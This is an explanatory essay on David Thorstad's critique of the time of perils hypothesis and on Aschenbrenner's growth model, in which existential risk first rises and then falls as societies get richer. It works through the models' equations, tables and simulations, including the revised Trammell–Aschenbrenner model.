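# Thorstad on Aschenbrenner's existential risk Kuznets curve and the time of perils

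## What the time of perils hypothesis has to show

The time of perils hypothesis is the claim that the risk of human extinction is high now but will fall to a very low level if humanity survives the dangerous period, which supporters usually expect to last a few centuries. For people who think the present risk is high, much of the case for putting extinction prevention ahead of other good causes depends on this hypothesis. In 2020 Leopold Aschenbrenner argued for it using an economic growth model in which risk rises as a society gets richer and later falls, because rich people will give up more consumption for safety. In *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022), the philosopher David Thorstad called this "probably the best" argument available but found it insufficient. He again found it insufficient in the later journal article *High risk, low reward*, where he called it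 "among the best" instead.

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of an equally complete and permanent loss of humanity's prospects. In *The Precipice*, Ord (2020) includes an irreversible collapse of civilisation and an inescapable dystopia. He puts the total risk for this century at about one in six, against perhaps one in a hundred for the twentieth. Thorstad calls this kind of view, that existential risk this century is very high, existential risk pessimism, and he sets the figure at 20% to have a number to work with. Pessimists often also hold what he calls the astronomical value thesis, the claim that the best available ways of reducing existential risk today have astronomical value. The definition sets no threshold for "astronomical", but reducing existential risk is supposed to be far more valuable than work on problems like poverty and global health.

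Thorstad (2023), in *High risk, low reward*, argues that these two views are in tension, though most people would expect them to support each other because a bigger threat is usually a better reason to act. He grants the pessimist the usual assumptions about expected value and the moral importance of future people, and the rest of his argument is arithmetic.

### The Simple Model

The arithmetic starts from a model that Thorstad takes over from Ord. Every century of human existence has the same value, v. Every century carries the same risk of extinction, r, and nothing of value happens afterwards. The chance of surviving i centuries is then (1 − r)^i, and adding up v times that chance for every future century gives the expected value of the future:

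v(1 − r)/r

At 20% risk, the whole future is worth four centuries. At 0.1% it is worth 999.

Suppose an action cuts this century's risk by a fraction f, from r to (1 − f)r, without changing the risk in later centuries. On the Simple Model the action is worth fv, whatever the value of r. When r is higher, the action adds more to the chance of surviving this century, but survivors can expect less value because they still face the higher risk in later centuries. Halving a 20% risk adds ten percentage points to the chance of survival, and survivors can expect five centuries' worth of value, counting the current century. Halving a 2% risk adds only one percentage point, but survivors can expect fifty centuries' worth. The expected gain in both cases is half a century's worth of value.

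This also caps the gain at the value of one century of human life, which is what eliminating this century's risk entirely would be worth. That is a great deal, but an action that removes a trillionth of the risk is worth only a trillionth of a century, and Thorstad notes that lifting several people out of poverty may be worth more. The pessimist's case is weaker still if reductions are measured in percentage points, because taking one point off a 20% risk is worth a tenth as much as taking one point off a 2% risk.

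For a pessimist who puts risk at 20% per century, neither growth in value nor a lasting reduction in risk makes reducing risk astronomically valuable. A 10% cut in this century's risk is worth 0.5v if the value of each century grows linearly and 4.5v if it grows with the square of time. A 10% cut in every century's risk, forever, is worth about 0.56v if value doesn't grow.

The problem comes from assuming that risk never changes. If existential risk stays at 20% per century, a long future is almost impossible, so surviving this century secures little future value. The pessimist's best response is to argue that risk is high only for the next few centuries.

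### A short danger and a safe aftermath

The phrase "the time of perils" comes from the astronomer Carl Sagan's *Pale Blue Dot* (1994). Sagan imagined that on many planets, intelligent beings might evolve and invent technology powerful enough to destroy their own civilisation. Some civilisations would set limits on what anyone may do and pass through this period safely, while others would perish. The philosopher Derek Parfit had already written in 1984 that the next few centuries would be the most important in human history, and in 2011 he called the present "the hinge of history". MacAskill (2020) traces these remarks in *Are we living at the hinge of history?* and points out that Parfit asserted the claim in his written work without arguing for it.

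Ord's version of the hypothesis is the most developed. Ord dates the dangerous period from the first atomic explosion and expects it to last no more than a small number of centuries, because humanity will either reduce the risk or destroy itself. At a risk of one in six per century, the chance of lasting twenty centuries is under 3%. This is a reason to think the danger will end soon, but not a reason to expect safety afterwards. Ord does think humanity will probably get through, on the ground that people can fix what people have caused.

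To see what the safe ending would be worth, Thorstad supposes that the perilous period lasts N centuries, each with risk r, and that risk then drops to a lower level for good. He calls that level the post-peril risk. Write V_safe for the value of the future to people who have reached safety, which is the Simple Model's formula with the post-peril risk in place of r. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction f is then worth:

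fv[1 − (1 − r)^N] + f·r(1 − r)^(N−1)·V_safe

The action adds f times r to the chance of surviving this century. The first term comes from whatever part of the perilous period the survivors live to see, and it never exceeds v. Only the second term can be large. It comes from their chance of living through the other N − 1 perilous centuries and reaching V_safe.

The time of perils hypothesis has to show two things. The perilous period must be short, because each additional century at 20% risk cuts the expected value of the safe future by a fifth. The risk after that period must also be very low, because V_safe, the value of the future once the perils end, is roughly v, the value of one century, divided by the risk per century. If that risk stays at 1% forever, the future is worth only 99 centuries. Thorstad's figures below are for a 10% cut in this century's risk, with the risk at 20% throughout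 the perilous period.

| Post-peril risk per century | N = 2 | N = 5 | N = 10 | N = 20 | N = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6v | 0.9v | 0.4v | 0.1v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 16v | 8.3v | 2.8v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.01% | 160v | 82v | 26.9v | 3v | 0.1v |

The text around this table, in both the 2022 paper and *High risk, low reward*, mistakenly gives 160 centuries for a post-peril risk of 0.1%. The table and the formula both give 16 centuries for that risk, and 160 for 0.01%. The error overstates the figure tenfold, in the hypothesis's favour, so correcting it slightly strengthens Thorstad's point.

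The two conditions trade off steeply, with about ten extra centuries of peril cancelling a tenfold fall in post-peril risk. The bottom row is also more demanding than it looks because, by Thorstad's account, Ord puts the risk from all natural causes, such as asteroids and supervolcanoes, at 0.01% over the next century. To reach the bottom row, humanity would have to bring the risk from its own activities down to practically nothing, unless it also reduced the natural risks.

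*High risk, low reward* uses an analogy to show why the length of the perilous period matters. Someone who faces a 20% chance of dying on each day of this weekend, but can expect a long and happy life if they survive, should devote a lot of resources to surviving the weekend. If the same daily risk lasted a year, they would almost certainly die whatever they did, and would do better to enjoy the time they had.

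The formula also helps explain why the hypothesis attracts pessimists. If the period of danger is short, a high present risk makes work to reduce it more valuable. With N = 2 and a post-peril risk of 0.01%, a 10% cut is worth about eight times as much when the present risk is 20% as when it is 2%, because there is more danger to remove and still a good chance of surviving the rest. With N = 20, the cut is worth more than four times as much at 2% as at 20%. Pessimism is therefore compatible with the astronomical value thesis only if the danger passes quickly and leaves very little risk behind.

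### Why the fall in risk needs an argument

Pessimists think existential risk is high because new technology has given people new ways to destroy themselves. Since technology will keep advancing, the same reasoning seems to imply that risk will rise. Ord expects it to increase each century if humanity's power keeps outgrowing its wisdom. Sagan listed dangers of our own making, from fossil fuels to the combination of biological warfare and molecular biology, and asked whether others, perhaps more serious, were still to come. MacAskill points out that if risk stays high indefinitely, humanity probably does not have a long future, and we lose the grounds for thinking that preventing extinction is enormously valuable.

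A pessimist might rely on only a small chance that the hypothesis is true, because the stakes are so high. With two perilous centuries and a post-peril risk of one in a billion, the same 10% cut is worth about 16 million centuries under the formula. Someone who gives that scenario a one-in-a-million chance should still value the cut at about 16 centuries. Thorstad posted a version of his paper in August 2022 on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site about how to do the most good. In the comments, he conceded that a small credence in a strong version of the hypothesis often yields astronomical value.

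Thorstad replied that any useful degree of credence in the hypothesis, even a small one, has to come from an argument. The hypothesis says that risk stayed at moderate levels for a long time, has recently risen and is still rising, will soon drop until it is barely noticeable, and will then stay there forever. Few quantities in nature behave like that. He thought that without some reason to expect the drop, most people would give the hypothesis less than one chance in a million, and maybe less than one in a billion. (At one in a billion, the 16 million centuries shrink to less than two years.) He added that a weaker hypothesis, in which risk falls but rises again from time to time, is easier to motivate without appealing to superintelligent AI, but is worth much less.

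One in a billion seems too low. Pessimists already believe much of what is odd about the story, namely that risk was low for most of 200,000 years and then jumped. After such a jump, a return to low risk is not obviously stranger than high risk forever. A civilisation that lasts for many centuries has also very probably faced risks well below 20%. These considerations make some kind of fall believable, but they give little support to the fall the pessimist needs, from 20% to 0.1% or 0.01%, within a few centuries and permanently. Thorstad seems right to ask for a mechanism that would produce a fall like that.

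Thorstad sets aside the possibility that advanced AI might end the danger, for example by putting civilisation under the control of a single entity able to manage existential risks. He says only that the questions this raises are too difficult to handle in a paper. This is a big exclusion, because many defenders of the hypothesis base it on AI. *Space settlement and the time of perils*, a critique of his work, describes it as "a big asterisk" on the argument. Thorstad's conclusion is best read as a claim about what the other arguments can support, and he examines three of them: space settlement, growing wisdom, and Aschenbrenner's curve.

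Sagan's answer to the time of perils was to settle space, because a species with many homes is hard to kill. Thorstad agrees that this would help against asteroids and supervolcanoes, but these make up a tiny part of Ord's one-in-six estimate of existential risk. The pessimist worries more about engineered pandemics and hostile AI, and if either of these could kill everyone on Earth, it could probably reach Mars too. Settlements around other stars might be far enough apart to be safe. The critique adds that, with enough of them, only a minority would have to survive for humanity to have a long future. But Thorstad expects settlement on that scale to take many millennia, and the table shows most of the value already lost if the perils last twenty centuries.

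The appeal to wisdom is vaguer. Ord, following Sagan, says humanity has too little wisdom for its power, and hopes it will acquire virtues such as prudence, patience and unity. Thorstad objects that neither explains why this should happen soon or how it would reduce risk by so much. On unity, for example, he argues that a country with 5% of the world's people has 5% of the world's lives at stake, so a united humanity would have at most twenty times as much reason to act. He thinks this is orders of magnitude too little to produce the required drop in risk.

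That comparison is loose, because having twenty times as much reason to act could reduce risk by more than a factor of twenty. The size of the reduction depends on how much more people would then spend on safety and how much safety that spending buys, and the appeal to wisdom doesn't explain either. Aschenbrenner's model has an equation for both, but Thorstad doubts whether consumption is really what creates the risk, as the model assumes, and whether actual societies would spend as much on safety as an ideal planner would.

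## How Aschenbrenner's model makes risk rise and then fall

In *Existential risk and growth* (2020), Aschenbrenner borrowed the shape of his curve from environmental economics. Pollution often gets worse as a poor country industrialises, and some economists think it falls again once the country is rich enough. They call this inverted U the environmental Kuznets curve, after Simon Kuznets, who proposed a similar path for income inequality. Stokey's *Are There Limits to Growth?* (1998) presents a simple model that generates the curve. In her model, people who already consume a lot gain little from consuming more, so they accept stricter limits on pollution.

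Stern (2004) points out that most models of this kind can produce an inverted U, but whether they do depends on their assumptions and on particular parameter values. Thorstad says it is widely conceded that the effect is too slow to prevent irresponsible levels of environmental harm, though it may prevent the most extreme warming. For existential risk, too, it matters both whether risk eventually falls and how soon.

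### Why richer people want more safety

Aschenbrenner needed a theory of how much people will give up to stay alive, because extinction ends life rather than just making it worse, as pollution does. He found one in research on health. Hall and Jones (2004), in *The Value of Life and the Rise in Health Spending*, asked whether Americans were responding rationally to higher incomes when they spent a growing share of their resources on health. As people get richer, each further increase in consumption adds less to their welfare, so extra days of life become relatively more attractive. Jones (2016), in *Life and Growth*, applied this idea to growth theory and showed that a society may choose much slower growth in consumption than it could achieve, because it values safety more. In a blog post, *My Favorite Chad Jones Papers*, Aschenbrenner recalls that *Life and Growth* was the first growth theory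 paper he read and became the basis for his own work.

He worked out his version in a September 2019 draft, also called *Existential Risk and Growth*. A person who consumes an amount c in a year gets this much welfare from it:

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ)/(1 − γ)

Here γ is the curvature of utility, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value, and ū is a constant that sets how good life is compared with death, which counts as zero. When γ is above 1, the second term is negative and shrinks towards zero as c grows, so no amount of consumption can lift welfare above ū. The value of a year of life, as a multiple of a year's consumption, is then:

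ū·c^(γ−1) + 1/(1 − γ)

With γ above 1, this multiple grows without limit. Suppose γ is 1.5 and someone who consumes $20,000 a year values a year of life at $80,000, or four times their consumption. If their consumption quadruples to $80,000, the multiple rises to ten, and they value a year of life at $800,000. With γ below 1, the multiple levels off, so getting richer eventually stops raising the share of their consumption people would give up for a given reduction in risk.

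Aschenbrenner's model doesn't require anyone to care about distant generations. He compares getting richer with becoming more patient, and calculates that for people who are already fairly well off, doubling consumption at γ = 1.5 raises concern for safety as much as cutting the rate at which they discount the future from 2% to 1.41%. At γ = 2 the equivalent cut is to 1%, but at γ = 1.1 it is only to 1.87%. So even if γ is above 1, people have to become enormously richer before their priorities change much when it is only slightly above.

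### Two sectors and a hazard rate

The model divides the economy into a consumption sector, with output C, and a safety sector, with output H. Safety output covers anything that makes a catastrophe less likely, such as pollution control, nuclear non-proliferation treaties and protective measures in laboratories.

C = A^α·L_c

H = B^α·L_h

L_c and L_h are the numbers of workers in each sector, A and B are the levels of technology, and α sets how much better technology raises each worker's output. Everyone else does research. If S_a researchers work on consumption technology and S_b on safety technology, then each year:

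increase in A = S_a^λ·A^φ

increase in B = S_b^λ·B^φ

When λ is below 1, doubling the number of researchers less than doubles the flow of new ideas. The other parameter, φ, describes how existing ideas affect the search for new ones. It is always below 1, so technology cannot keep growing at a steady rate unless the number of researchers grows too. If the share of people in each job stays fixed, output per person in both sectors eventually grows at αλ/(1 − φ) times the rate of population growth.

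The hazard rate, the probability of existential catastrophe per year given survival so far, depends on both outputs:

δ = δ̄·C^ε·H^(−β)

A 1% increase in consumption output raises the hazard by about ε%, and a 1% increase in safety output lowers it by about β%. The constant δ̄ sets the overall level of the hazard. C and H are world totals, not amounts per person. This is because the risk that an engineered pathogen escapes, for example, depends on the total amount of hazardous biotechnology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) later revised the model in *Existential Risk and Growth* so that technology creates the risk.

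The chance of surviving to any date is e^(−R), where R is the cumulative risk, or the area under the hazard rate, up to that date. Long-run survival is possible only if R stays finite. At a constant hazard of 0.1% a year, humanity has about a 37% chance of lasting a thousand years and less than one chance in 20,000 of lasting ten thousand. If the hazard starts at 0.1% but shrinks by 1% of its value every year, R never exceeds about 0.1, and humanity has a 90% chance of never destroying itself. The model leaves out asteroids and other natural threats, which Aschenbrenner treats as negligible next to man-made ones.

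### What happens to risk as the economy grows

If both sectors double in size, the hazard is multiplied by 2^(ε−β). Aschenbrenner calls ε − β the scale effect of existential risk, and says that in a sense it measures "the fragility of the world". Earlier economic work on catastrophes implicitly set it to zero, so that spending a constant share of output on safety would keep risk constant. He lets it take other values and compares two ways of dividing people's work. In one, the shares going to safety never change. In the other, the optimal allocation, a single planner chooses the shares to maximise expected welfare, discounting the future at the same rate as ordinary people do.

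| | Fixed shares | Optimal allocation, γ ≤ 1 | Optimal allocation, γ > 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε below β | Risk falls to zero; survival possible | Risk falls to zero; survival possible | Risk falls to zero; survival possible |
| ε above β, but (ε − β)/β below αλ/(1 − φ) | Risk grows without limit; catastrophe certain | Risk does not fall fast enough; catastrophe certain | Risk falls to zero; survival possible |
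| (ε − β)/β above αλ/(1 − φ) | Catastrophe certain | Catastrophe certain | Catastrophe certain |

When ε is below β, growth makes the world safer without any special concern for safety. When ε is above β and the shares are fixed, risk grows exponentially, though not always quickly. With ε = 0.4, β = 0.3, and population and output per person each growing by 1% a year, the hazard grows by 0.2% a year and takes about 350 years to double.

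The inverted U comes from the cell where ε is moderately above β, γ is above 1 and the planner can move people into safety. If ℓ is the share of workers who produce consumption goods, the planner's rule for dividing workers is:

(1 − ℓ)/ℓ = βδṽ/(1 − εδṽ)

Here ṽ is the discounted value of future life, measured in years of current consumption. The numerator is what an extra safety worker contributes by lowering the hazard. The denominator is what an extra consumption worker contributes, minus the harm from the additional risk. At first δṽ is small, and nearly everyone makes consumption goods. As people get richer, ṽ rises. When εδṽ gets close to 1, more consumption is hardly worth the danger it brings, so the planner moves almost everyone into safety.

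This rule also determines how fast risk eventually falls. The planner never lets δṽ rise above 1/ε, because beyond that point more consumption would do more harm than good. Since ṽ grows (γ − 1) times as fast as consumption per person, the hazard δ must shrink at the same rate to keep δṽ constant, which is fast enough to keep cumulative risk finite. People still get richer, because consumption technology improves faster than the consumption sector loses workers. If γ is below 1, ṽ does not grow this way, the hazard settles at a constant level above zero, and catastrophe eventually occurs.

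In the bottom row, the hazard keeps rising even if everyone works on safety. Population growth of n raises the hazard by (ε − β)n a year through the scale effect, and better safety technology can lower it by at most β·αλ/(1 − φ)·n a year, which is less. Halting population growth doesn't help for long, because progress in safety technology halts too and the hazard stays high. Cutting consumption year after year would contain the risk, but would eventually make life worse than death. Aschenbrenner calls this the economist's version of the Fermi Paradox, the puzzle of why we see no sign of other civilisations.

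### The evidence on which case is ours

Most empirical estimates put γ above 1, so the main uncertainty is over ε and β. Aschenbrenner argues that ε is probably larger than β. World output has grown many times over in the past century, and risk from technology seems to have grown too, through developments such as nuclear weapons, climate change and engineered pandemics. If safety spending did not fall as a share of output over the same period, the hazard equation implies that ε exceeds β. He could not find good data on safety spending, but thinks its share of output has increased, since people made almost no effort to prevent existential catastrophe one or two centuries ago.

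This argument gives stronger grounds for ruling out the top row of the table than the bottom one. The more safety output grew while risk was still rising, the weaker its effect on risk must be compared with that of consumption. Suppose consumption output rose tenfold and safety output a hundredfold. If risk still increased, ε must be more than twice β, so (ε − β)/β is above 1. Catastrophe would then be certain unless αλ/(1 − φ) exceeded (ε − β)/β. Aschenbrenner takes a range of 1/2 to 2 for αλ/(1 − φ) from earlier work, and thinks the lower end may be more realistic because research seems to have sharply diminishing returns.

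Aschenbrenner acknowledges that the doomed case "appears surprisingly possible", and gives an example in which αλ/(1 − φ) is 1/2, ε is 1/2 and β is anything below 1/3. But he concentrates on the middle row, partly because he considers it the most likely and partly because nothing anyone does can secure humanity's long-run future in the bottom row. The second reason makes sense for someone deciding where to direct their efforts, but it does not support the claim that risk will fall.

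*Existential risk and growth deep dive 3*, the last post in a series about the paper, suggests that estimating ε − β would take historical figures for the size of both sectors and for the chance of a man-made catastrophe. It describes the figures for safety as very hard to get and those for catastrophe as "close to impossible". The answer would matter a good deal for priorities because, according to the post, work with near-term benefits looks better if catastrophe is inevitable, while reducing existential risk looks better if catastrophe is likely but avoidable.

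### The simulated curve

Aschenbrenner simulated the optimal allocation to see what might happen between now and the distant future. The 2019 draft uses γ = 1.5, ε = 0.4, β = 0.3, a discount rate of 2% and population growth of 1%. He chose the remaining values so that one year in the simulation resembles the present, with a year of life worth four years of consumption, consumption per person growing by about 1% a year, about 95% of workers in the consumption sector and a hazard of about 0.1%. He says this is an illustration, not a formal calibration, and that other reasonable values give similarly shaped curves.

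In the model, the hazard starts low and is still climbing today. Workers then begin to move into safety, and researchers follow later, but for centuries the growing scale of the economy outweighs their efforts. The hazard eventually peaks and then declines exponentially. Starting from today, humanity's chance of long-run survival in the model is about 19.3%.

That number depends heavily on the assumed hazard of 0.1% a year. This is a little under 10% per century, about half the figure Thorstad uses for the pessimist. If today's hazard were his 20% per century and the rest of the curve rose in proportion, the chance of survival would be about 2.5%.

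The decline is also slow. With the simulation's values for γ, ε, β and population growth, the model's long-run formula implies that the hazard halves every 250 years if αλ/(1 − φ) is 2, and every 2,500 years if it is 1/2. Thorstad's most favourable case has a post-peril risk of 0.01% per century. Reaching that from 10% takes about ten halvings, which at the long-run rate means at least 2,500 years after the hazard has peaked and returned to today's level. The model therefore predicts very low risk eventually, but not a short perilous period. At the bottom of the range for αλ/(1 − φ), lowering the simulation's β from 0.3 to 0.26 would make catastrophe certain.

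Aschenbrenner next asked whether faster growth would help. Growth in the model ultimately comes from population, so he doubled population growth to 2% for thirty years around the present. The hazard rises faster at first and stays above its original path for hundreds of years. But people also become rich and move into safety sooner, which brings the hazard down sooner. The total area under the hazard curve shrinks, and the probability of long-run survival rises from 19.3% to about 20.8%. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) explains the result as a trade of higher risk each year for fewer years of risk.

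The gain requires a permanent increase in the size of the economy. When he instead simulated a temporary boom, with forty years of 2% population growth followed by forty years of none, the population ended up where it would have been anyway, and the probability of survival fell by about 0.17 percentage points. The boom added risk without making later generations richer. Stopping growth permanently would be much worse, because the hazard would stay high until catastrophe struck.

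Aschenbrenner takes the curve as theoretical support for the idea that we live in a time of perils. On his account, people today are rich enough to have created the means to destroy themselves but not yet rich enough to care sufficiently about the danger. He thinks people who care about the long-term future therefore have unusual influence. Safety work now reduces the area under the hump, and since few people do it, good opportunities probably remain. If the hazard were never going to fall, the same work would only delay an existential catastrophe.

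He warns that the curve describes an optimal allocation, which real societies may not achieve. He also warns that it plays out over hundreds or even thousands of years, which makes the prediction hard to test. Someone with data for a few centuries on either side of the present would probably see only rising risk, whether or not risk would eventually fall.

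## Is it consumption or technology that creates the risk?

Thorstad rates Aschenbrenner's curve highly as an argument for the time of perils, but doubts that consumption is what creates the risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner later rebuilt the model in a way that responds to this doubt.

### Thorstad's objection

The 2020 model suits climate change well. People heat the planet by producing and consuming, and they can reduce the danger by consuming less or by paying for reforestation and carbon capture. But climate change is a small part of what worries pessimists. As Thorstad notes, Ord puts the existential risk from climate change over the next century at one in a thousand, which is less than 1% of his estimate of total existential risk.

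Pessimists worry much more about rogue AI and engineered pathogens. *High risk, low reward* attributes these risks to technological growth. The danger from AI grows with advances in machine learning, and the danger from bioterrorism grows as people get better at synthesising, analysing and distributing biological materials. If that is right, slowing technological growth might do more for safety than slowing consumption.

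One possible repair is to replace consumption with technology in the hazard equation. Thorstad sees no reason to expect Aschenbrenner's results to survive this change. In the model, technology is an input to production and consumption is an output, so a theorem about consumption need not hold for technology. Technology also affects both sectors, whereas consumption output does not directly affect safety output.

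This matters because Aschenbrenner's proofs rely on society being able to cut risk sharply by moving workers and researchers into safety. Thorstad points out that extra workers may not achieve much with the technology they have, and that new safety technology can itself be dangerous.

His example is asteroids. An impact in the Cretaceous period apparently killed every land mammal over five kilograms, and a similar one could wipe out humanity. With current technology, more workers could stockpile food, but full safety would require a way to deflect large asteroids. Leading pessimists, including Ord, think research on deflection is a bad idea. People would probably use the technology for mining and military purposes, and those uses are more likely to send an asteroid towards Earth than away from it.

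The example is an odd one to use against Aschenbrenner, whose model leaves out natural risks. But the same thing could happen with engineered pathogens. Research into how a virus might become more dangerous can help both people developing a vaccine and someone who wants to release the virus.

### How much the original model depends on consumption

Technology does raise risk in the 2020 model, but only indirectly. Better consumption technology lets each worker produce more, and the hazard rises with total consumption. "Consumption" can be read loosely as the amount of dangerous technology in use, and on that reading the model is less naive than Thorstad's description suggests.

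In this model, unused technology is harmless. If workers leave the consumption sector, the hazard drops at once, however advanced the technology they leave behind. This assumption is right for a coal plant, which emits nothing while idle, but wrong for a published method of making a pathogen, because a small group can use the method even if the rest of the biotechnology industry has shut down.

In Aschenbrenner's simulation, about 95% of workers make consumption goods. Suppose half of them moved into safety work. If consumption creates the risk, the fall in consumption output would cut the hazard by about 24%, and the roughly tenfold increase in safety workers would cut what remained by about half. If the level of technology creates the risk instead, only the increase in safety workers would reduce the hazard, which would still fall by about half.

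The model's result depends partly on the assumption that consumption drives risk, but more on the assumption that safety workers can reliably reduce it. Thorstad's remarks about the limits and dangers of safety work are therefore a bigger problem for the model than his complaint about consumption.

Technology never declines in the 2020 model, so if it drove risk directly, society could stop adding to the danger but could never remove it by producing less. That makes the long run harder to judge, and a new proof would be needed to show whether risk would still fall fast enough.

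### The revised model

Trammell and Aschenbrenner offered a new model in December 2024. They agree with Thorstad that the time of perils hypothesis had "largely been asserted without strong defense". In their third footnote, they mention his criticism of the earlier draft and write that they believe the new model "is robust to this criticism", but they don't explain how. They presumably mean his objection about technology, since the new model still has an ideal planner and so can hardly answer his other doubt, about whether real societies would spend as much on safety as such a planner would.

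The new model has no separate sectors, workers or researchers. A is now the general level of technology, which also sets the most that society could consume, and it grows at a constant rate g whatever anyone does. The planner chooses only x, a number between 0 and 1:

C = A·x

δ = δ̄·A^α·x^β

At x = 1, society consumes everything it can and makes no sacrifice for safety. A lower x might represent a ban on a risky production process or spending on safety measures such as pandemic detection.

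α and β have different meanings here than in the 2020 model, where α described how much technology raises a worker's output and β how strongly safety output lowers the hazard. Here, a 1% rise in technology raises the hazard by about α% if policy stays the same, and a 1% cut in x lowers the hazard by about β%.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept the pessimist's starting point by assuming that α is above zero, so technology always makes the world more dangerous unless policy responds. They also assume that β is above 1, so each further sacrifice adds less safety than the one before, and that β is greater than α.

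Suppose α is 1 and β is 2. If technology doubles and policy stays the same, the hazard doubles. If the planner also halves x, consumption returns to its old level and the hazard falls to half of what it was originally.

At first the planner makes no sacrifice at all, because people are poor enough that extra consumption is worth the danger. The hazard grows at α times the growth rate of technology. This continues until a date the authors call t*, after which the planner chooses x so that:

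β·δ·v = C^(1−γ)

The left side is the expected loss from a small proportional increase in consumption, where v is the discounted value of civilisation's future. The right side is the gain in welfare. If γ, the curvature of utility, is above 1, the gain shrinks towards zero as people get richer, while v levels off. The hazard therefore has to shrink as well, and in the long run it falls at a rate of:

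g·(β − α)(γ − 1)/(β + γ − 1)

Long-run survival is possible only if γ is above 1. If γ is below 1, the hazard settles above zero, much as in the 2020 model. If γ is exactly 1, the hazard falls in proportion to 1/t, which is too slow for long-run survival. People still get richer after t*, because technology improves faster than x falls.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation uses α = 1, β = 2, γ = 1.5, a discount rate of 2% and technology growth of 2% a year. It can be read as starting in 1949, when a nuclear war between superpowers first became possible, which puts the present in year 75. The simulated hazard in year 75 is about 0.1% a year. It peaks around year 100 and then starts to decline, and humanity's chance of long-run survival from the present is about 65%.

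This is much higher than the 19.3% in Aschenbrenner's original simulation, but the difference isn't a reason for optimism. The authors chose α, β and δ̄ partly to make the curve clear, which included having the hazard start falling at about year 100. Because they built the early peak into the simulation, it isn't evidence that the hazard will actually peak early.

They also point out an unappealing feature of the model: the hazard rises only while society makes no sacrifice for safety. In reality, risk has arguably kept rising even after people started spending on safety. They can produce this pattern by changing the hazard function near x = 1 so that the first sacrifices are extremely effective. This change does not affect the long-run decline.

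### What the revised model answers

In the new model, technology raises the hazard directly, and the Kuznets curve still appears. This answers the objection that consumption drove the risk in the earlier model. It also removes the worry about inputs and outputs, because Trammell and Aschenbrenner prove the result again for a hazard that depends on technology. In an appendix, they prove more general versions that don't need these exact equations and that allow some new technologies to make the world safer even without a change in policy.

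Thorstad's point about the limits and dangers of safety work is another matter. Replacing x with C/A in the hazard equation gives:

δ = δ̄·A^(α−β)·C^β

Because β is greater than α, the hazard falls whenever technology improves and consumption stays the same, so society can always lower risk by holding consumption fixed and spending all the gains from new technology on safety. The authors state this when they introduce the assumption. Thorstad's point about safety work also applies again here, but that is an inference from the formula, which the authors don't draw in their footnote about him.

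In his asteroid case, a deflection system that could also be used as a weapon would count as part of A, and its dangers would raise α. If extra spending on safety achieved little with existing technology, β would be low. If α were 1.5 and β only 1.2, the hazard would rise by about 23% each time technology doubled, even if society put the whole gain into safety.

The authors say that if β is no greater than α, catastrophe is unavoidable unless consumption falls towards zero, which they regard as "the destruction of civilization by other means". They conclude that speeding up or slowing growth would then not affect whether civilisation survives. This is a reason to set the case aside when choosing a policy, as with the doomed case in the 2020 paper, but it is no reason to believe that β is greater than α.

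A narrow margin would also be a problem. If β were 1.1 instead of 2 and the simulation's other values stayed the same, the hazard would decline less than a sixth as fast in the long run.

The appendix contains some evidence about β. Trammell and Aschenbrenner start from an estimate by Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley that $400 billion of well-targeted spending over ten years would reduce the risk of existential catastrophe in that decade by at least 0.1 percentage points, from 1.85%. This would cut the risk by at least 5.4% for about 0.06% of world consumption, which implies a β of more than 86.

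They use the figure to defend diminishing returns, and say that the argument works even if the estimate is only correct to within three orders of magnitude. That margin seems too wide. The proportional cut in risk is about 85 times the proportional sacrifice, so the argument would fail if the estimate were more than about 85 times too high.

A β of 86 would very likely be greater than α, but the estimate covers only the first, cheapest steps, at a time when the world spends almost nothing on existential safety. The long-run decline in risk depends on how the hazard behaves when x is close to zero and society is sacrificing nearly everything it could consume. The authors acknowledge that their calculation does not show that β stays constant.

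The model also assumes that the hazard approaches zero as x does, at any level of technology. This is a milder version of the original model's assumption that idle technology is harmless. Bans and monitoring are a more plausible way to contain dangerous knowledge than moving workers to another sector, but the model still assumes that enough bans and monitoring would contain it completely.

### Holding a technology and developing it

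Thorstad suggests that slowing technology might be a good way to reduce risk. Whether it is depends on the distinction between state risk and transition risk, which his objection overlooks. State risk is the danger of having a technology, such as the chance in any given year that someone uses a nuclear arsenal. Transition risk is the danger of developing one, such as the chance that an experiment goes wrong the first time anyone tries it.

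The hazard equation above describes state risk, for which Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that slowing down is usually a mistake. If the hazard depends only on the level of technology, a society that advances half as fast spends twice as long at every dangerous level. They imagine a disaster that returns the world to its 1924 condition. The hazard might be much lower than today's for a while, but humanity would then have to live through the last century's nuclear standoffs and biotechnological dangers again. Stopping altogether would make catastrophe certain, as in the 2020 model.

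In their simulation, jumping ten years ahead today would raise the chance of survival by about 0.7 percentage points, because humanity would skip ten years of risk.

This result applies only to speeding up everything together. The authors accept that holding back pathogen engineering while supporting vaccines may well improve safety more than changing the pace of all research. They can therefore agree with much of what Thorstad says about slowing dangerous technologies, as long as the slowdown is selective.

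The case for growth is weaker when the risk is transition risk. Jones has modelled this risk as a game of Russian roulette in which each new technology carries some chance of catastrophe, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom has compared invention to drawing balls from an urn, some of which might be destructive. If a set of experiments is equally dangerous whether people run them quickly or slowly, speed does not change the cumulative risk, but stopping before the most dangerous experiments would reduce it.

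To cover these cases, Trammell and Aschenbrenner multiply the hazard by the yearly increase in technology raised to a power, ζ. If technology advances twice as fast over some range, the hazard per year is multiplied by 2^ζ, but crossing that range takes half as long, so without any change in policy the total risk is multiplied by 2^(ζ−1). Faster progress therefore reduces risk if ζ is below 1 and increases it if ζ is above 1.

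With this change, the hazard still follows the same curve if technology grows at a steady rate, except that α + ζ replaces α. The assumption that safety can keep up is now stronger, because it requires β to be greater than α + ζ.

Faster progress is also safer when a planner responds to the danger than when there is no policy response. Once society is making sacrifices for safety, a brief acceleration reduces cumulative risk as long as ζ is below 1 + β/(γ − 1). With β = 2 and γ = 1.5, that limit is 5. If ζ were 2, and α low enough for the model to work, briefly doubling the speed of progress would cut the risk from that stretch of development by about a third, whereas doubling it without a policy response would double the risk.

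The authors point out that this result depends on a convenient assumption about safety measures. In their equation, one sacrifice protects against every experiment under way at the time. That is reasonable for monitoring wastewater, which can reveal an outbreak from any of a hundred laboratories, but not for protective equipment, which each laboratory needs for itself. They describe their treatment of transition risk as "in no sense a thorough study", and think it likely that in other plausible models policy would not make acceleration safer.

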